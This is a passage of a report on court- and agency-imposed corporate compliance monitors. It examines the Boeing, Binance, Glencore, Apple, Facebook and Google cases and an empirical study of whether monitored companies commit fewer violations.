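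None of this gave him the power to refuse. Under binding precedent, a judge must presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith and can't replace their view of the public interest with his own. Like Gleeson in the HSBC case, he had little control over how the government settled a criminal case on his docket.

Thirty-one families asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, to revive the case (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the court refused on 31 March 2026. It held that Boeing's breach had made any challenge to the 2021 agreement moot, that the department had met its duty to consult the families about the NPA, and that appeals courts could not review the dismissal itself under the law on victims' rights. Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same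 court had called their challenge "premature" in 2023 and now said it came too late.

The families then asked the full court to close what they called a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused on 22 May, and its ruling took effect on 18 June (U.S. Department of Justice, case history in *United States v. The Boeing Company*). By September, payments from the new victims' fund were about to begin (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Each victim's estate gets an equal share of about $1.28 million.

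### Could the FAA do a monitor's job?

Prosecutors justified the 2025 deal partly by pointing to the FAA, which had increased its oversight of Boeing after January 2024 and promised to keep it up. A government lawyer told O'Connor that the consultant would work "next to Boeing" to make sure the company dealt with the FAA's concerns. This argument has some force because the FAA has the technical staff and the legal authority to judge how Boeing builds planes, and a fraud lawyer who second-guessed the agency could leave Boeing with two sets of instructions. Under Galeotti's rules, issued 17 days before the NPA, adequate supervision by another agency is a reason not to appoint a monitor.

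But Boeing's crime was deceiving the FAA. A regulator that relies on a company's description of its product will make bad decisions when that description is false, and closer supervision helps only if the regulator checks the description. In 2021, prosecutors treated the fact that one FAA group knew the truth about MCAS as a point in Boeing's favor. But it also meant that one FAA office had the right information while another approved pilot training based on the wrong information.

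A monitor could check Boeing's statements to the FAA without judging its engineering. Suppose the monitor picks 50 finished planes and learns from shift notes that mechanics removed 300 parts from them. If 40 of those parts have no removal record, Boeing has been certifying planes on incomplete paperwork, even if every part was put back.

The removal records also show the limits of this reply. The FAA already knew about the problem with them and had acted on it many times, and Boeing still did not fix it, though it had not hidden it. A monitor could not have ordered a fix, but it could have told prosecutors about the problem while they had a criminal charge pending.

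Nobody knows whether a monitor appointed in 2021 would have caught the manufacturing faults. The crime concerned what two pilots told the FAA about training, so a monitor might have spent three years on Boeing's communications with regulators and never looked at a factory. Standard Chartered's monitor similarly tested software in New York while Iranian faxes arrived in Dubai. Prosecutors designed the 2024 plea deal after they had found the factory problems, but even its monitor would have had no mandate to review manufacturing processes and decisions. But a monitor who read a sample of Boeing's internal complaints would probably have found the stamping reports, since there were hundreds of them.

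## Binance, and the monitorships ended early since 2025

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, received two monitors when it pleaded guilty in November 2023. One reports to the Justice Department and the other to the Treasury. In 2025 prosecutors discussed removing the Justice Department's monitor early. By September 2026 they were investigating whether Binance had broken sanctions on Iran again.

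### What Binance admitted

For years, customers could open a Binance account and trade with only an email address, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*. The company's compliance staff knew this would attract criminals. One joked that Binance needed a banner asking "is washing drug money too hard these days". Binance also knew that its software for matching buyers with sellers would pair Americans with Iranians, but it did nothing to prevent this. This led to more than $898 million in illegal trades between January 2018 and May 2022.

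Binance pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transfer business, to a conspiracy that included breaking anti-money-laundering law, and to supplying services to Iran without permission. Its founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, resigned and pleaded guilty to a related charge. The company agreed to pay about $4.3 billion to settle with the Justice Department, two Treasury offices and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives.

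The authorities had little reason to trust Binance's promise to reform. It had been slow to give prosecutors recordings of meetings in which executives discussed American law. FinCEN, the Treasury office that collects suspicious activity reports, found hundreds of thousands of potentially suspicious transactions on the exchange, none of which Binance had reported (FinCEN 2023).

### Two monitors with overlapping jobs

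The Justice Department and FinCEN each required a monitor in its settlement with Binance. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which enforces sanctions, relied on FinCEN's monitor.

| | Justice Department's monitor | Treasury's monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Frances McLeod of Forensic Risk Alliance, a consulting firm | Sharon Cohen Levin of Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm |
| Term | Three years | Five years, with a possible extension of up to one year |
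| Main task | Check that Binance keeps its plea agreement | Check that Binance keeps FinCEN's order and the other settlements, including the plea |
| If Binance fails | Possible new charges or a longer monitorship | A suspended penalty of $150 million, and FinCEN can reopen its case |

The plea also requires Binance's chief executive and head of compliance to certify the program at the end of the term, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Memorandum Regarding Plea Proceedings* (2023). Binance had to keep Zhao out of its management until three years after the monitor's appointment.

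FinCEN's order gives Levin access to records, premises and employees, subject to attorney-client privilege and local law. She also proposes two outside consultants for Binance to hire. One reviews transactions from 2018 to 2022 to find those Binance should have reported. The other reviews the anti-money-laundering program and must determine, among other things, whether the chief executive's office or the team serving the biggest customers can overrule compliance staff who want to remove a customer. Levin does not have to judge whether Binance files American suspicious activity reports on new transactions, presumably because Binance had promised to leave the American market.

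If Binance withholds information without good reason, Levin must tell FinCEN immediately. She must also report actual misconduct to FinCEN alone, and she and FinCEN decide together when Binance learns of the report. FinCEN can demand the $150 million on its own judgment, with payment due within ten days. This penalty is much quicker than a criminal trial, but it is less than 4 percent of what Binance had already agreed to pay.

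### The change of candidate

FinCEN asked Binance for at least three candidates, ranked by preference, and kept the right to reject them all. If it thought Binance was not proposing people in good faith, it could advertise the job and choose from the applicants.

The Justice Department and FinCEN both favored Sullivan & Cromwell at first. Levin had led the money laundering unit at the US Attorney's Office in Manhattan, Bloomberg reported in early 2024. But Sullivan & Cromwell had represented FTX, a rival exchange, before and after it collapsed in 2022, and had billed more than $170 million for the bankruptcy. FTX customers were suing the firm, and critics said it should have noticed the fraud at FTX. The firm said its earlier work for FTX had been limited. According to Bloomberg's *FTX Controversy Derails Top Law Firm's Bid for Binance Role* (2024), the criticism worried Justice Department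 officials enough to look elsewhere, while FinCEN still wanted the firm.

The department chose McLeod. *Binance Says Sullivan & Cromwell, FRA To Serve As Monitors* (Keely, 2024) reported that Binance confirmed both appointments on 13 May 2024. This was almost three months after the target date. The two authorities looked at the same firm and the same history and disagreed about whether the firm was suitable, which suggests that the rules on conflicts of interest leave a lot to judgment.

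### Talks on ending the monitorship

Binance began trying to remove its monitors well before their terms ended. In September 2025 it was discussing McLeod's removal with prosecutors, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). Two days after that report, Senator Elizabeth Warren and two other Democrats asked the Justice Department whether Binance was keeping the agreement. They complained that prosecutors had failed to "meaningfully answer" questions Warren had sent in May, according to CryptoSlate's *Elizabeth Warren probes Justice Department over Binance 2023 settlement terms*.

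President Trump pardoned Zhao that October. House Democrats then wrote to the department and the Treasury to object and to ask about both monitorships. Their later letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casten (2026), describes Binance's business ties to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company backed by the Trump family. It cites a Bloomberg investigation that found Binance had helped create the company's digital dollar, USD1, and a Forbes estimate that Binance held 87 percent of the USD1 in circulation. These ties are a reason to want an explanation for any favor to Binance, but they do not prove that it received any favors, and prosecutors did not remove McLeod.

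### The Iran reports

In February 2026 several news organizations reported that Binance's own investigators had found more than $1 billion moving through the exchange to wallets linked to Iran, and that the company had suspended or fired them after they warned executives. Weiss (2026) reported in *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors* that Binance said the dismissals had nothing to do with the findings. Richard Teng, the chief executive, said the company had found no sanctions violations, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet. Nobody has published evidence that settles why the investigators lost their jobs.

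Unchained dates the transfers to between March 2024 and August 2025, so they began before Binance had monitors and continued for more than a year after it did. FinCEN's timetable may help explain why its monitor did not stop them. Levin had 60 days to propose the consultant who would review the anti-money-laundering program, and the consultant then had up to a year to report. If Levin started in May 2024, that report would have been due around July 2025, when the transfers were nearly over. The consultant checking old transactions was reviewing a period that ended in 2022.

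Levin may also have had trouble getting information. The House letter cites press reports that she had asked Binance about the transfers and that Binance had blocked many of her earlier requests. HSBC's monitor reportedly met similar resistance, but his team also had to deal with foreign bank secrecy laws and visa offices. If the reports about Binance are right, the company itself was the obstacle, and FinCEN could have treated its refusals as a breach.

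### Letters from Congress and the Treasury

On 17 April 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), asked the Justice Department whether Binance had obstructed McLeod, whether she had reported any misconduct, and whether anyone had discussed ending her work early. He also asked for all of her reports and wrote to FinCEN about its monitor. Neither McLeod nor Levin responded to Weiss's requests for comment.

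The Treasury also privately told Binance to comply fully with the monitoring program, according to a report in The Information that Bankless' *Binance Receives Compliance Demand from U.S. Treasury* summarized. It had sent a letter asking for records and employee interviews to investigate possible sanctions violations, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). Binance replied that it was committed to cooperating with the monitor and welcomed "constructive feedback".

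A week later, on 14 May, ten House Democrats wrote to both departments and, unusually, to the two monitors. They asked when Levin had first learned of the transfers, whether she now had the information she wanted, and what her latest report said. The answers would help show whether the monitorship was working, but FinCEN's order keeps the reports among four federal authorities unless the law requires their release or FinCEN decides that releasing them would help it do its job. Senate Democrats led by Adam Schiff were still asking for updates in June, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*.

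### The investigation and the monitors' status

On 14 September 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan sued to seize $61 million in cryptocurrency. They said two Chinese companies, Blessed Trust and Hexa Whale, had used Binance accounts to move money from Iranian oil sales, as part of a network of wallets that had handled over $1.5 billion. They did not name Binance as a defendant. *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) reports that a separate criminal investigation is examining whether Binance's staff knew about the trades.

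Binance's own review arrived at a much lower figure. It found that about $126 million had reached wallets linked to Iran after passing through several others, including up to $24 million tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Binance says no account traded directly with an Iranian entity and that it removed Blessed Trust in January 2026. The totals measure different things, since prosecutors counted everything the network handled and Binance counted only what it could trace to Iran. A monitor with access to the accounts could still help explain the gap of more than a billion dollars.

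Tysen Duva, head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, confirmed in October that the department was also reviewing whether Binance had complied with its 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Duva did not say that Binance had violated the settlement, and the investigation could end without charges.

McLeod was still in place in late September, and her term runs until May 2027. Levin's five-year term runs until 2029. On those terms, both are still monitoring Binance in December 2026. Cryptocurrency was stolen from Binance in October 2026, and Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that the FBI has seized more than $1.2 billion of it. The theft has no known link to the monitors' work. FinCEN's order directs Levin to focus on money laundering and sanctions, not the exchange's security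 against theft.

### Glencore, NatWest and Stericycle

Other companies have won early release from their monitors. Glencore, a Swiss mining and commodities company, settled bribery and market-manipulation charges in 2022 and accepted two monitors for three years. Prosecutors said at the time that some of its compliance improvements were new and that nobody had tested whether they would prevent similar crimes.

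In March 2025 prosecutors ended both of Glencore's monitorships. They said they had "assessed the facts and circumstances" and were using their "sole discretion" under the plea agreement, as quoted in Global Relay's *DOJ ends energy giant Glencore's monitorship early*. Glencore said it had made "significant progress" and that the department had recognized this. That may be true, since the monitors had been at work for about two years. But the prosecutors' explanation leaves open whether anyone had run the tests that were missing in 2022.

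Global Relay also points out that the administration was in conflict with both monitors' law firms. In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order against one of them, Jenner & Block, directing officials to end the firm's government contracts and review its lawyers' security clearances. The other, Ropes & Gray, had received a letter from a federal agency about its employment practices. There is no evidence that either dispute affected Glencore's case. Still, a monitor who works for a large law firm is exposed to government pressure unrelated to the company being monitored.

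The department has also ended the monitorships of NatWest, a British bank, and Stericycle, a medical-waste company, according to *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships* (Owen, 2026), which gives no reasons for either decision. These cases, the May 2025 memorandum and the replacement of Boeing's proposed monitor with a consultant suggest a shift toward leaving more of the checking to companies and prosecutors. Critics of monitors welcome the shift because they consider monitors expensive or ineffective.

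Monitors have fared better in civil antitrust cases. Owen counts six of ten settlements announced by the department's Antitrust Division after May 2025 that allow for a monitor. Owen is a former Antitrust Division lawyer whose article appears on the website of Guidepost Solutions, a firm that does monitoring work. Owen therefore has an interest in the subject, but offers a plausible reason for using monitors in these cases. When a company promises to sell a factory to get a merger approved, no regulator is already watching, so the division must either check the sale itself or appoint someone else to do it.

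### Who can end a monitorship

FinCEN's order allows Levin's term to end early only if circumstances have changed enough that Binance no longer needs a monitor and Binance has met the order's other requirements. This condition is stricter than the wording prosecutors relied on for Glencore. But FinCEN decides "in its exclusive discretion" whether Binance meets it, and the order doesn't require FinCEN to publish its reasons.

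Having two monitors gives some protection. If prosecutors removed McLeod, Levin would still have to check whether Binance was complying with its plea agreement. But the president can fire both the Attorney General and the Treasury Secretary, so a president who wanted Binance left alone could have both monitors removed.

The possibility of early release can also weaken a monitor who stays. Suppose a company has 18 months left in its monitorship and believes it has an even chance of being released within six. It would be tempted to answer a difficult request for data slowly, because the request may soon lapse. The monitor can complain only to the authority that is considering whether to end the monitorship.

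Political support for Binance has been mixed. The administration pardoned Zhao, but it also kept McLeod in place and opened a criminal investigation of the company. Either her confidential reports or newspaper coverage may have persuaded prosecutors that Binance still needed watching. If the department had released Binance from the monitorship in September 2025, when the two sides were negotiating, the public could not have known then about the Iranian transfers, because the press did not report them until five months later.

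## Technology companies: Apple and Facebook

A judge imposed a monitor on Apple after it lost a trial, whereas the companies in the earlier cases had agreed to theirs. Apple resisted the monitor for two years. Facebook accepted regular outside assessments in a settlement and hired the assessor itself. The assessor found Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period in which the company learned that a political consultancy had misused data on millions of its users.

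### Apple's monitor

Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired to fix e-book prices, and her injunction of September 2013 gave the company's monitor, Michael Bromwich, a narrow job. He had to assess whether Apple's antitrust policies and procedures were "reasonably designed to detect and prevent violations" and whether its antitrust training was comprehensive and effective. His term was two years, which Cote could extend a year at a time.

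The Justice Department and the states that had sued alongside it recommended Bromwich as the monitor. Apple could object, but unlike most companies that settle, it could not nominate anyone without their agreement. The plaintiffs also had to approve his fees, which Apple paid.

Bromwich's fees caused a dispute at once. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour for himself, including a 15 percent administrative fee, and $1,025 an hour for a lawyer with the antitrust expertise he lacked. Within two weeks of his appointment, he had billed $138,432. Mediation later reduced his rate to $1,000 an hour.

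Apple and Bromwich also disagreed about when he could start. Six days after his appointment, Bromwich asked to interview Apple's directors. Apple told him to wait, because the injunction directed him to assess its policies as they stood after 90 days and the company was still writing them. Bromwich replied that he understood from private conversations with Cote that he should start quickly. He then wrote to Tim Cook, the chief executive, and to the board, proposing that they deal with him directly instead of through Apple's outside lawyers. Cote ruled in January 2014 that Apple's people could have a lawyer present at interviews. She had also suggested meeting Bromwich privately every month, but dropped the idea when Apple objected.

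Apple asked the courts to remove its monitor, Michael Bromwich. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, refused in *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), but its judges were uneasy that Apple's opponents had nominated the monitor and then negotiated his pay. They called this arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". Bromwich had made matters worse by giving those opponents a sworn statement, which they filed with their brief against Apple. The court thought this was poor practice but not enough to disqualify him.

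Judge Jesse Furman agreed with the result but put much of the blame on Apple. Under Cote's procedure for complaints about the monitor, Apple had ten days to raise a complaint with the government's lawyers and could bring it to her if the two sides failed to settle it. Apple mostly ignored it. For instance, Apple objected to the early start but did not tell Cote until the 90 days were almost over. Furman's argument is the stronger one, since Cote dealt quickly with the complaints that did reach her.

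### What Bromwich could examine

The appeals court had already limited Bromwich's role in February 2014, when it refused to suspend the monitorship. The government's lawyers accepted a narrow reading of the injunction to avoid a suspension. Under that reading, Bromwich could assess whether Apple's compliance program was appropriate and how the company explained it to staff, but not investigate whether staff were obeying antitrust law.

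This distinction was hard to apply. In June 2015 Apple announced Apple Music, a streaming service that depended on deals with record labels, much as its e-book business had depended on deals with publishers. Bromwich asked how Apple had used its new antitrust policies and training in those negotiations. He considered the question central to judging whether the program worked, but Apple considered it a forbidden inquiry into whether the company was obeying the law.

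Bromwich (2015), in *Fourth Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, recounts that weeks of letters produced very little. At the end of the summer, Apple directors and executives told him in interviews that they had often discussed the antitrust risks of the deals with record labels. Apple had resisted giving him this evidence even though it favored the company, and Bromwich wrote that Apple had been "its own worst enemy".

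Attorney-client privilege was a bigger obstacle. From his first report on, Bromwich recommended that Apple systematically identify where its business might break antitrust law. Apple assigned this risk assessment to its lawyers and then claimed privilege over the results. Bromwich offered to do without the results if Apple told him how they had changed its compliance program. He thought Apple had agreed, but Apple later said it had promised only to describe the process. Bromwich found out that Apple's staff had interviewed 19 in-house lawyers and 18 business people, but he found out little about what they had learned. Lawyers did much of Apple's antitrust compliance work, so the company could claim privilege over a large part of what he was there to assess. Volkswagen's monitor had similar disputes over documents.

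Apple also tried to decide which training sessions the monitor could watch. Its plan for 2015 listed four that he could attend, two that he could see on video and three that he could not see at all. He eventually watched six in person and five on video, but none of the sessions for in-house lawyers. He noted that Cote had found Apple's lawyers central to the e-books affair.

Despite all this, Apple's program changed a great deal. In *Report of the External Compliance Monitor*, Bromwich (2014) could describe only a few short interviews, mostly with lawyers. By September 2015 he had interviewed Cook and the whole board, and about 10,000 employees had taken an online antitrust course. Apple had started with almost no formal antitrust procedures and now had a set that Bromwich considered well designed, "at least on paper". But Apple had not told him whether or how it was using them, so he could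 not say whether they worked.

### How the monitorship ended

Neither side asked Cote to extend the monitorship. In a joint letter from the Justice Department and Apple (2015), the government's lawyers complained that Apple had "never embraced a cooperative working relationship" with Bromwich. But they gave more weight to Apple's new compliance program and its acceptance of most of his more than 100 recommendations. Apple pointed out that he had conducted over 100 interviews and that it had hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to evaluate the program.

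The government planned to rely on Apple's antitrust compliance officer, a position the injunction required for another three years. As an employee, she could see privileged material that Bromwich could not. Bromwich praised her work but doubted her independence. Apple had hired her four years out of law school, she reported to its chief compliance officer, and she sometimes seemed to Bromwich to see herself as an advocate for the company.

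In *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, Cote (2015) let the monitorship expire that October and wrote that Apple had "entirely revamped" its program. The record supports her on policies and training. The only sign that Apple's executives had also changed how they negotiated was their own accounts in interviews about Apple Music. When Bromwich asked for supporting documents, Apple produced a few calendar entries and one redacted email.

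### Facebook's 2012 order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook denied this but settled. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required the company to run a comprehensive privacy program and to have an outside professional assess it, first after 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose PwC as the assessor, subject to the approval of an FTC official.

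Each assessment had to list Facebook's privacy controls and explain why they suited the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. The assessor also had to "certify that the privacy controls are operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance of privacy. Read literally, this wording allowed only a favorable conclusion. Facebook had to send the first assessment to the FTC but could keep later ones until the agency asked for them.

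Commissioner Thomas Rosch voted against the order, partly because he doubted that it covered what outside apps did with users' data. The majority replied that Facebook would be liable if an app's conduct contradicted Facebook's own privacy promises.

### How PwC missed Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, acquired Facebook data that an outside app had collected. Facebook's executives learned of this in December 2015, according to CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks*. PwC's third assessment, which covered the two years to February 2017, found that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively throughout. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained a redacted copy of the assessment in 2018, after the scandal broke. EPIC (2018) put the number of affected users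 at 87 million.

PwC checked some of what Facebook told it. Facebook (2013) told the FTC that, for the first assessment, the firm spent fifteen weeks at the company's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. PwC also tested individual controls. By 2015 Facebook's program consisted of nine "assertions" (management's statements of what the program does) and 61 controls that supported them.

But Facebook's assertions set the scope of PwC's assessment. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes PwC's 2017 opinion as "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". In this kind of work, which accountants call attestation, management makes a claim and the accountant gives an opinion on it. The accountant may test the claim thoroughly and still miss a danger that management left out.

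Suppose a social network requires every app developer to accept a rule against selling users' data. An assessor testing this control picks 50 developers, finds 50 signed acceptances and reports that the control works. A developer who signed the rule and then sold the data would pass. To catch that developer, the assessor could create 500 fictitious users, each with an email address used nowhere else, and sign them up for the 50 apps. If strangers start writing to 30 of those addresses, data is leaking.

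The published copy has too many redactions to show how PwC examined Facebook's controls over apps. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* pointed out that it is also unclear whether Facebook told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. PwC may have known and given a favorable opinion anyway. If it didn't know, an assessor could spend two years reviewing Facebook's privacy program without hearing about the company's worst known privacy failure.

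PwC also left independently operated affiliates out of its assessment, except where they used Facebook's own privacy controls, because it read the order as covering only Facebook itself. When FTC staff asked in June 2015 how the latest assessment had dealt with the companies Facebook had bought, PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook (2015) passed it on to the agency. Facebook had bought WhatsApp during the period the assessment covered, but the affiliates' names are blacked out in the published letters. FTC staff asked about acquisitions again in 2017, so they were reading the assessments and could see that scope was a problem.

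PwC depended on Facebook for its next assignment, but replacing PwC would probably not have been enough. Even an assessor that the FTC had picked and paid could have reached the same conclusion if its job was to check the controls on Facebook's list.

### The 2019 order

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* sets out the government's July 2019 allegations that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data, misleading them about what outsiders could obtain, and failing to maintain a reasonable privacy program. The last allegation contradicted PwC's opinions. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a much stricter order.

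| | 2012 order | 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| FTC's power over the assessor | Approves | Approves and can remove |
| Basis of the assessment | In practice, the program as management described it | The assessor's own fact-gathering, sampling and testing |
| Who receives the reports | FTC gets the first, and later ones on request | FTC, Justice Department and a committee of Facebook's board |
| Businesses covered | Facebook, with independent affiliates left out in 2015 | Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram |
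| Certification by executives | None | Quarterly and annual |

The order also dealt with the power of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, by creating a privacy committee of independent directors. Shareholders can remove these directors only with two-thirds of the votes, which is more than Zuckerberg controls, according to the FTC's majority statement (2019). The committee must talk to the assessor both with and without management present. It also approves the compliance officers who run the privacy program, and only the committee can remove them.

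Zuckerberg and those officers must each certify that Facebook is complying. The FTC (2019) announced that a false certification exposes them to civil and criminal penalties. The risk of these penalties gives Zuckerberg a personal reason to ask questions about compliance.

Another new rule requires Facebook to report to the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering that someone has compromised the data of 500 or more users, according to the law firm Hunton. If that rule had applied in December 2015, and Facebook had treated Cambridge Analytica as such an incident, PwC would have learned of it by the following month.

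There is little evidence on how the new order has worked. The first assessment covered only six months. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, wrote that the settlement had improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach to privacy. In May 2023, however, the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the program. The agency proposed further restrictions, including a ban on profiting from minors' data. The company, by then called Meta, disputed the FTC's power to change the settlement, and the commissioners issued a decision on that power in January 2025 (FTC, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of*, 2025).

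Both accounts come from interested parties. But an assessor whose findings the FTC could use against the company is better than one whose reports had repeatedly cleared it.

### Google's technical committee

A newer court order puts software experts in the monitor's role. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally monopolized internet search, and in December 2025 he ordered it to share parts of its search index and user data with rivals, among other remedies. A five-member technical committee helps him check that Google complies. The committee also screens the companies that will receive the data, to prevent leaks, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

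No single party controls the committee's membership. The Justice Department nominated Tammy Savage, who chairs it, the states nominated Gerry Campbell, and Google nominated Professor John Abowd. Mehta appointed all three in January 2026. They then chose Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive, and Mehta approved both. This process avoids Apple's complaint that its opponents had picked the monitor, and it avoids the arrangement at Facebook, which could pick its own assessor.

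The technical committee in the Google search antitrust case has been the subject of arguments over money and access. Google wanted members to work part-time for pay closer to that of expert witnesses, PYMNTS reported. May (2026) reported in June, in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*, that Judge Mehta thought Google deserved more information about the committee. By August the committee had set up a legal entity that could hire staff. But a Department of Justice court filing shows that the parties were still negotiating how far Google would protect those staff from legal costs and what the staff could be made to disclose if they had to testify.

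The committee's future also depends on the appeals court in Washington. LegalTech Monitor (2026) reported in March that both sides had appealed and that the committee was to keep working while the court considers the case.

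## What studies find about monitored companies

HSBC, Volkswagen, Binance and the other companies described so far drew reporters, lawsuits and letters from Congress because something had gone badly wrong. Their histories can't show what monitors usually achieve, or what would have happened without them. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) compared companies that had monitors with similar companies that did not. The monitored companies had 18 to 25 percent fewer recorded violations while the monitor was there. After the monitor left, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

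### How the comparison works

The study covers 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department signed with publicly listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Fifty-nine, or 31 percent, required a monitor. Foreign bribery was the most common offense, accounting for 67 of the settlements and 27 of the monitorships. Because every company had settled, comparing those with and without monitors can separate the effect of having a monitor from the effects of getting caught, paying a penalty and promising to reform.

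Gallo and colleagues counted violations using Violation Tracker, the nonprofit Good Jobs First's database of penalties from 47 federal agencies. The companies had 8,820 violations between 2000 and 2019. The count includes every kind of violation, from unpaid wages to bribery, whether or not it resembled the original offense.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose monitored companies went from 5 violations a year before their settlements to 4 during them, while unmonitored companies went from 3 to 2.8. Violations fell by 1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second, so the estimated effect of the monitors is a reduction of 0.8 violations a year. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate depends on the assumption that without monitors they would have changed by the same amount. Violations in the two groups did follow similar trends before the settlements.

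That assumption could still be wrong, because prosecutors don't assign monitors at random. They were more likely to require one when the company paid a larger penalty or had to change its board, and about 20 percentage points less likely when the company had reported its own misconduct. Companies with more independent directors also got monitors less often.

Gallo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with companies that were more alike. They first grouped companies by size, penalty, independent directors, self-reporting and required board changes, and found 23 to 25 percent fewer violations at the monitored ones. Next they gave more weight to the unmonitored companies that most resembled the monitored ones, which raised the estimate to between 25 and 32 percent. Finally, they matched companies whose settlements described their compliance duties in similar words. In this comparison,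 monitored companies had about 18 or 19 percent fewer violations, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

Matching can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as a prosecutor's private impression that a company's managers were hopeless. Gallo and colleagues calculated that such differences would need to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the whole result. They also point out that whether a company got a monitor depended partly on which administration was in office and which prosecutors had the case. This helps the comparison because some similar companies got different treatment for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

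Regulators may also find fewer violations because they relax when they know a monitor is on site. Gallo and colleagues tested this using EPA inspections and found no statistically significant drop at monitored companies. But among companies that the EPA inspected at all, they estimated roughly 23 percent fewer inspections during a monitorship, a result that only just missed the study's loosest threshold for significance. Less attention from regulators could therefore explain part of the fall in violations.

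### How many violations a monitor prevents

Gallo and colleagues write that a monitored company commits about 8 to 12 fewer violations than an unmonitored one. This range is 18 to 25 percent of 46, the average number of violations per company in the study.

But the average of 46 violations per company covers 20 years, and the average monitorship lasted 31 months. If violations were spread evenly, a company would have 2.3 a year, or about 6 during a monitorship. A reduction of 18 to 25 percent therefore means that a typical monitor prevents 1 to 1.5 recorded violations. A few companies with hundreds of violations also raise the average. The median company had only 20 in the whole period.

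Whether a monitorship is worth the money depends on which violations it prevents. Gallo and colleagues estimate from public sources and conversations with lawyers that a monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million on average, including the monitor's team, or about 2 percent of the companies' average net income. One reportedly cost $130 million. These costs are high if the monitor prevents only one workplace safety fine, but low if it prevents a fraud like Volkswagen's.

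### After the monitor leaves

Gallo and colleagues conclude that companies return to their earlier level of violations after the monitor leaves. Their baseline estimates are that monitored companies have 23 percent fewer violations than unmonitored companies during the monitorship and about 9 percent fewer afterward. The later estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 26 percent fewer violations to 12 percent more. The study therefore gives no good evidence of a lasting benefit, but it doesn't rule one out.

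The researchers also tried to measure whether monitors changed how managers think. They used software to count words related to ethics and compliance in the question-and-answer part of executives' calls with investors, where answers are less scripted. During monitorships, this measure rose by 24 to 28 percent relative to unmonitored companies. The figures don't clearly show that it fell back afterwards, as Gallo and colleagues say it did. In the analysis limited to longer transcripts, the estimated increase was 0.31 points during the monitorship and 0.34 points after it, though the second estimate is less precise and could be due to chance.

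Monitorships led by someone who had been a monitor before were associated with more lasting change on this measure, as were longer monitorships. Only about a quarter of the monitors whose backgrounds the researchers could trace had done the job before, while 72 percent were former prosecutors. Neither experience nor length was significantly linked to the number of violations, perhaps because there were too few monitorships to detect a link, so the evidence that experienced monitors produce lasting reform rests on what executives say to investors.

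The effect of required board changes may last longer than the effect of a monitor. Companies whose settlements required such changes had about 19 percent fewer violations than other settling companies during the agreement and about 15 percent fewer afterwards, though the evidence for the second figure is weaker. The pattern held whether or not the company also had a monitor. One plausible reason is that new directors or a new board committee can stay after the agreement ends, while the monitor has to leave.

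The study also found that monitored companies applied for fewer patents after the monitor left than unmonitored companies did. The article reports the gap as 43 patents, but the underlying estimate appears to mean 43 percent. The estimated value of their patents, based on how share prices reacted when the companies received them, fell by 56 percent. Their research spending had already dropped relative to other companies during the monitorship. Gallo and colleagues suggest that monitored companies avoid risky projects. This is possible, but both patent results meet only the study's loosest threshold for statistical significance, and a company in serious legal trouble may cut research for other reasons.

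### Studies of the settlements themselves

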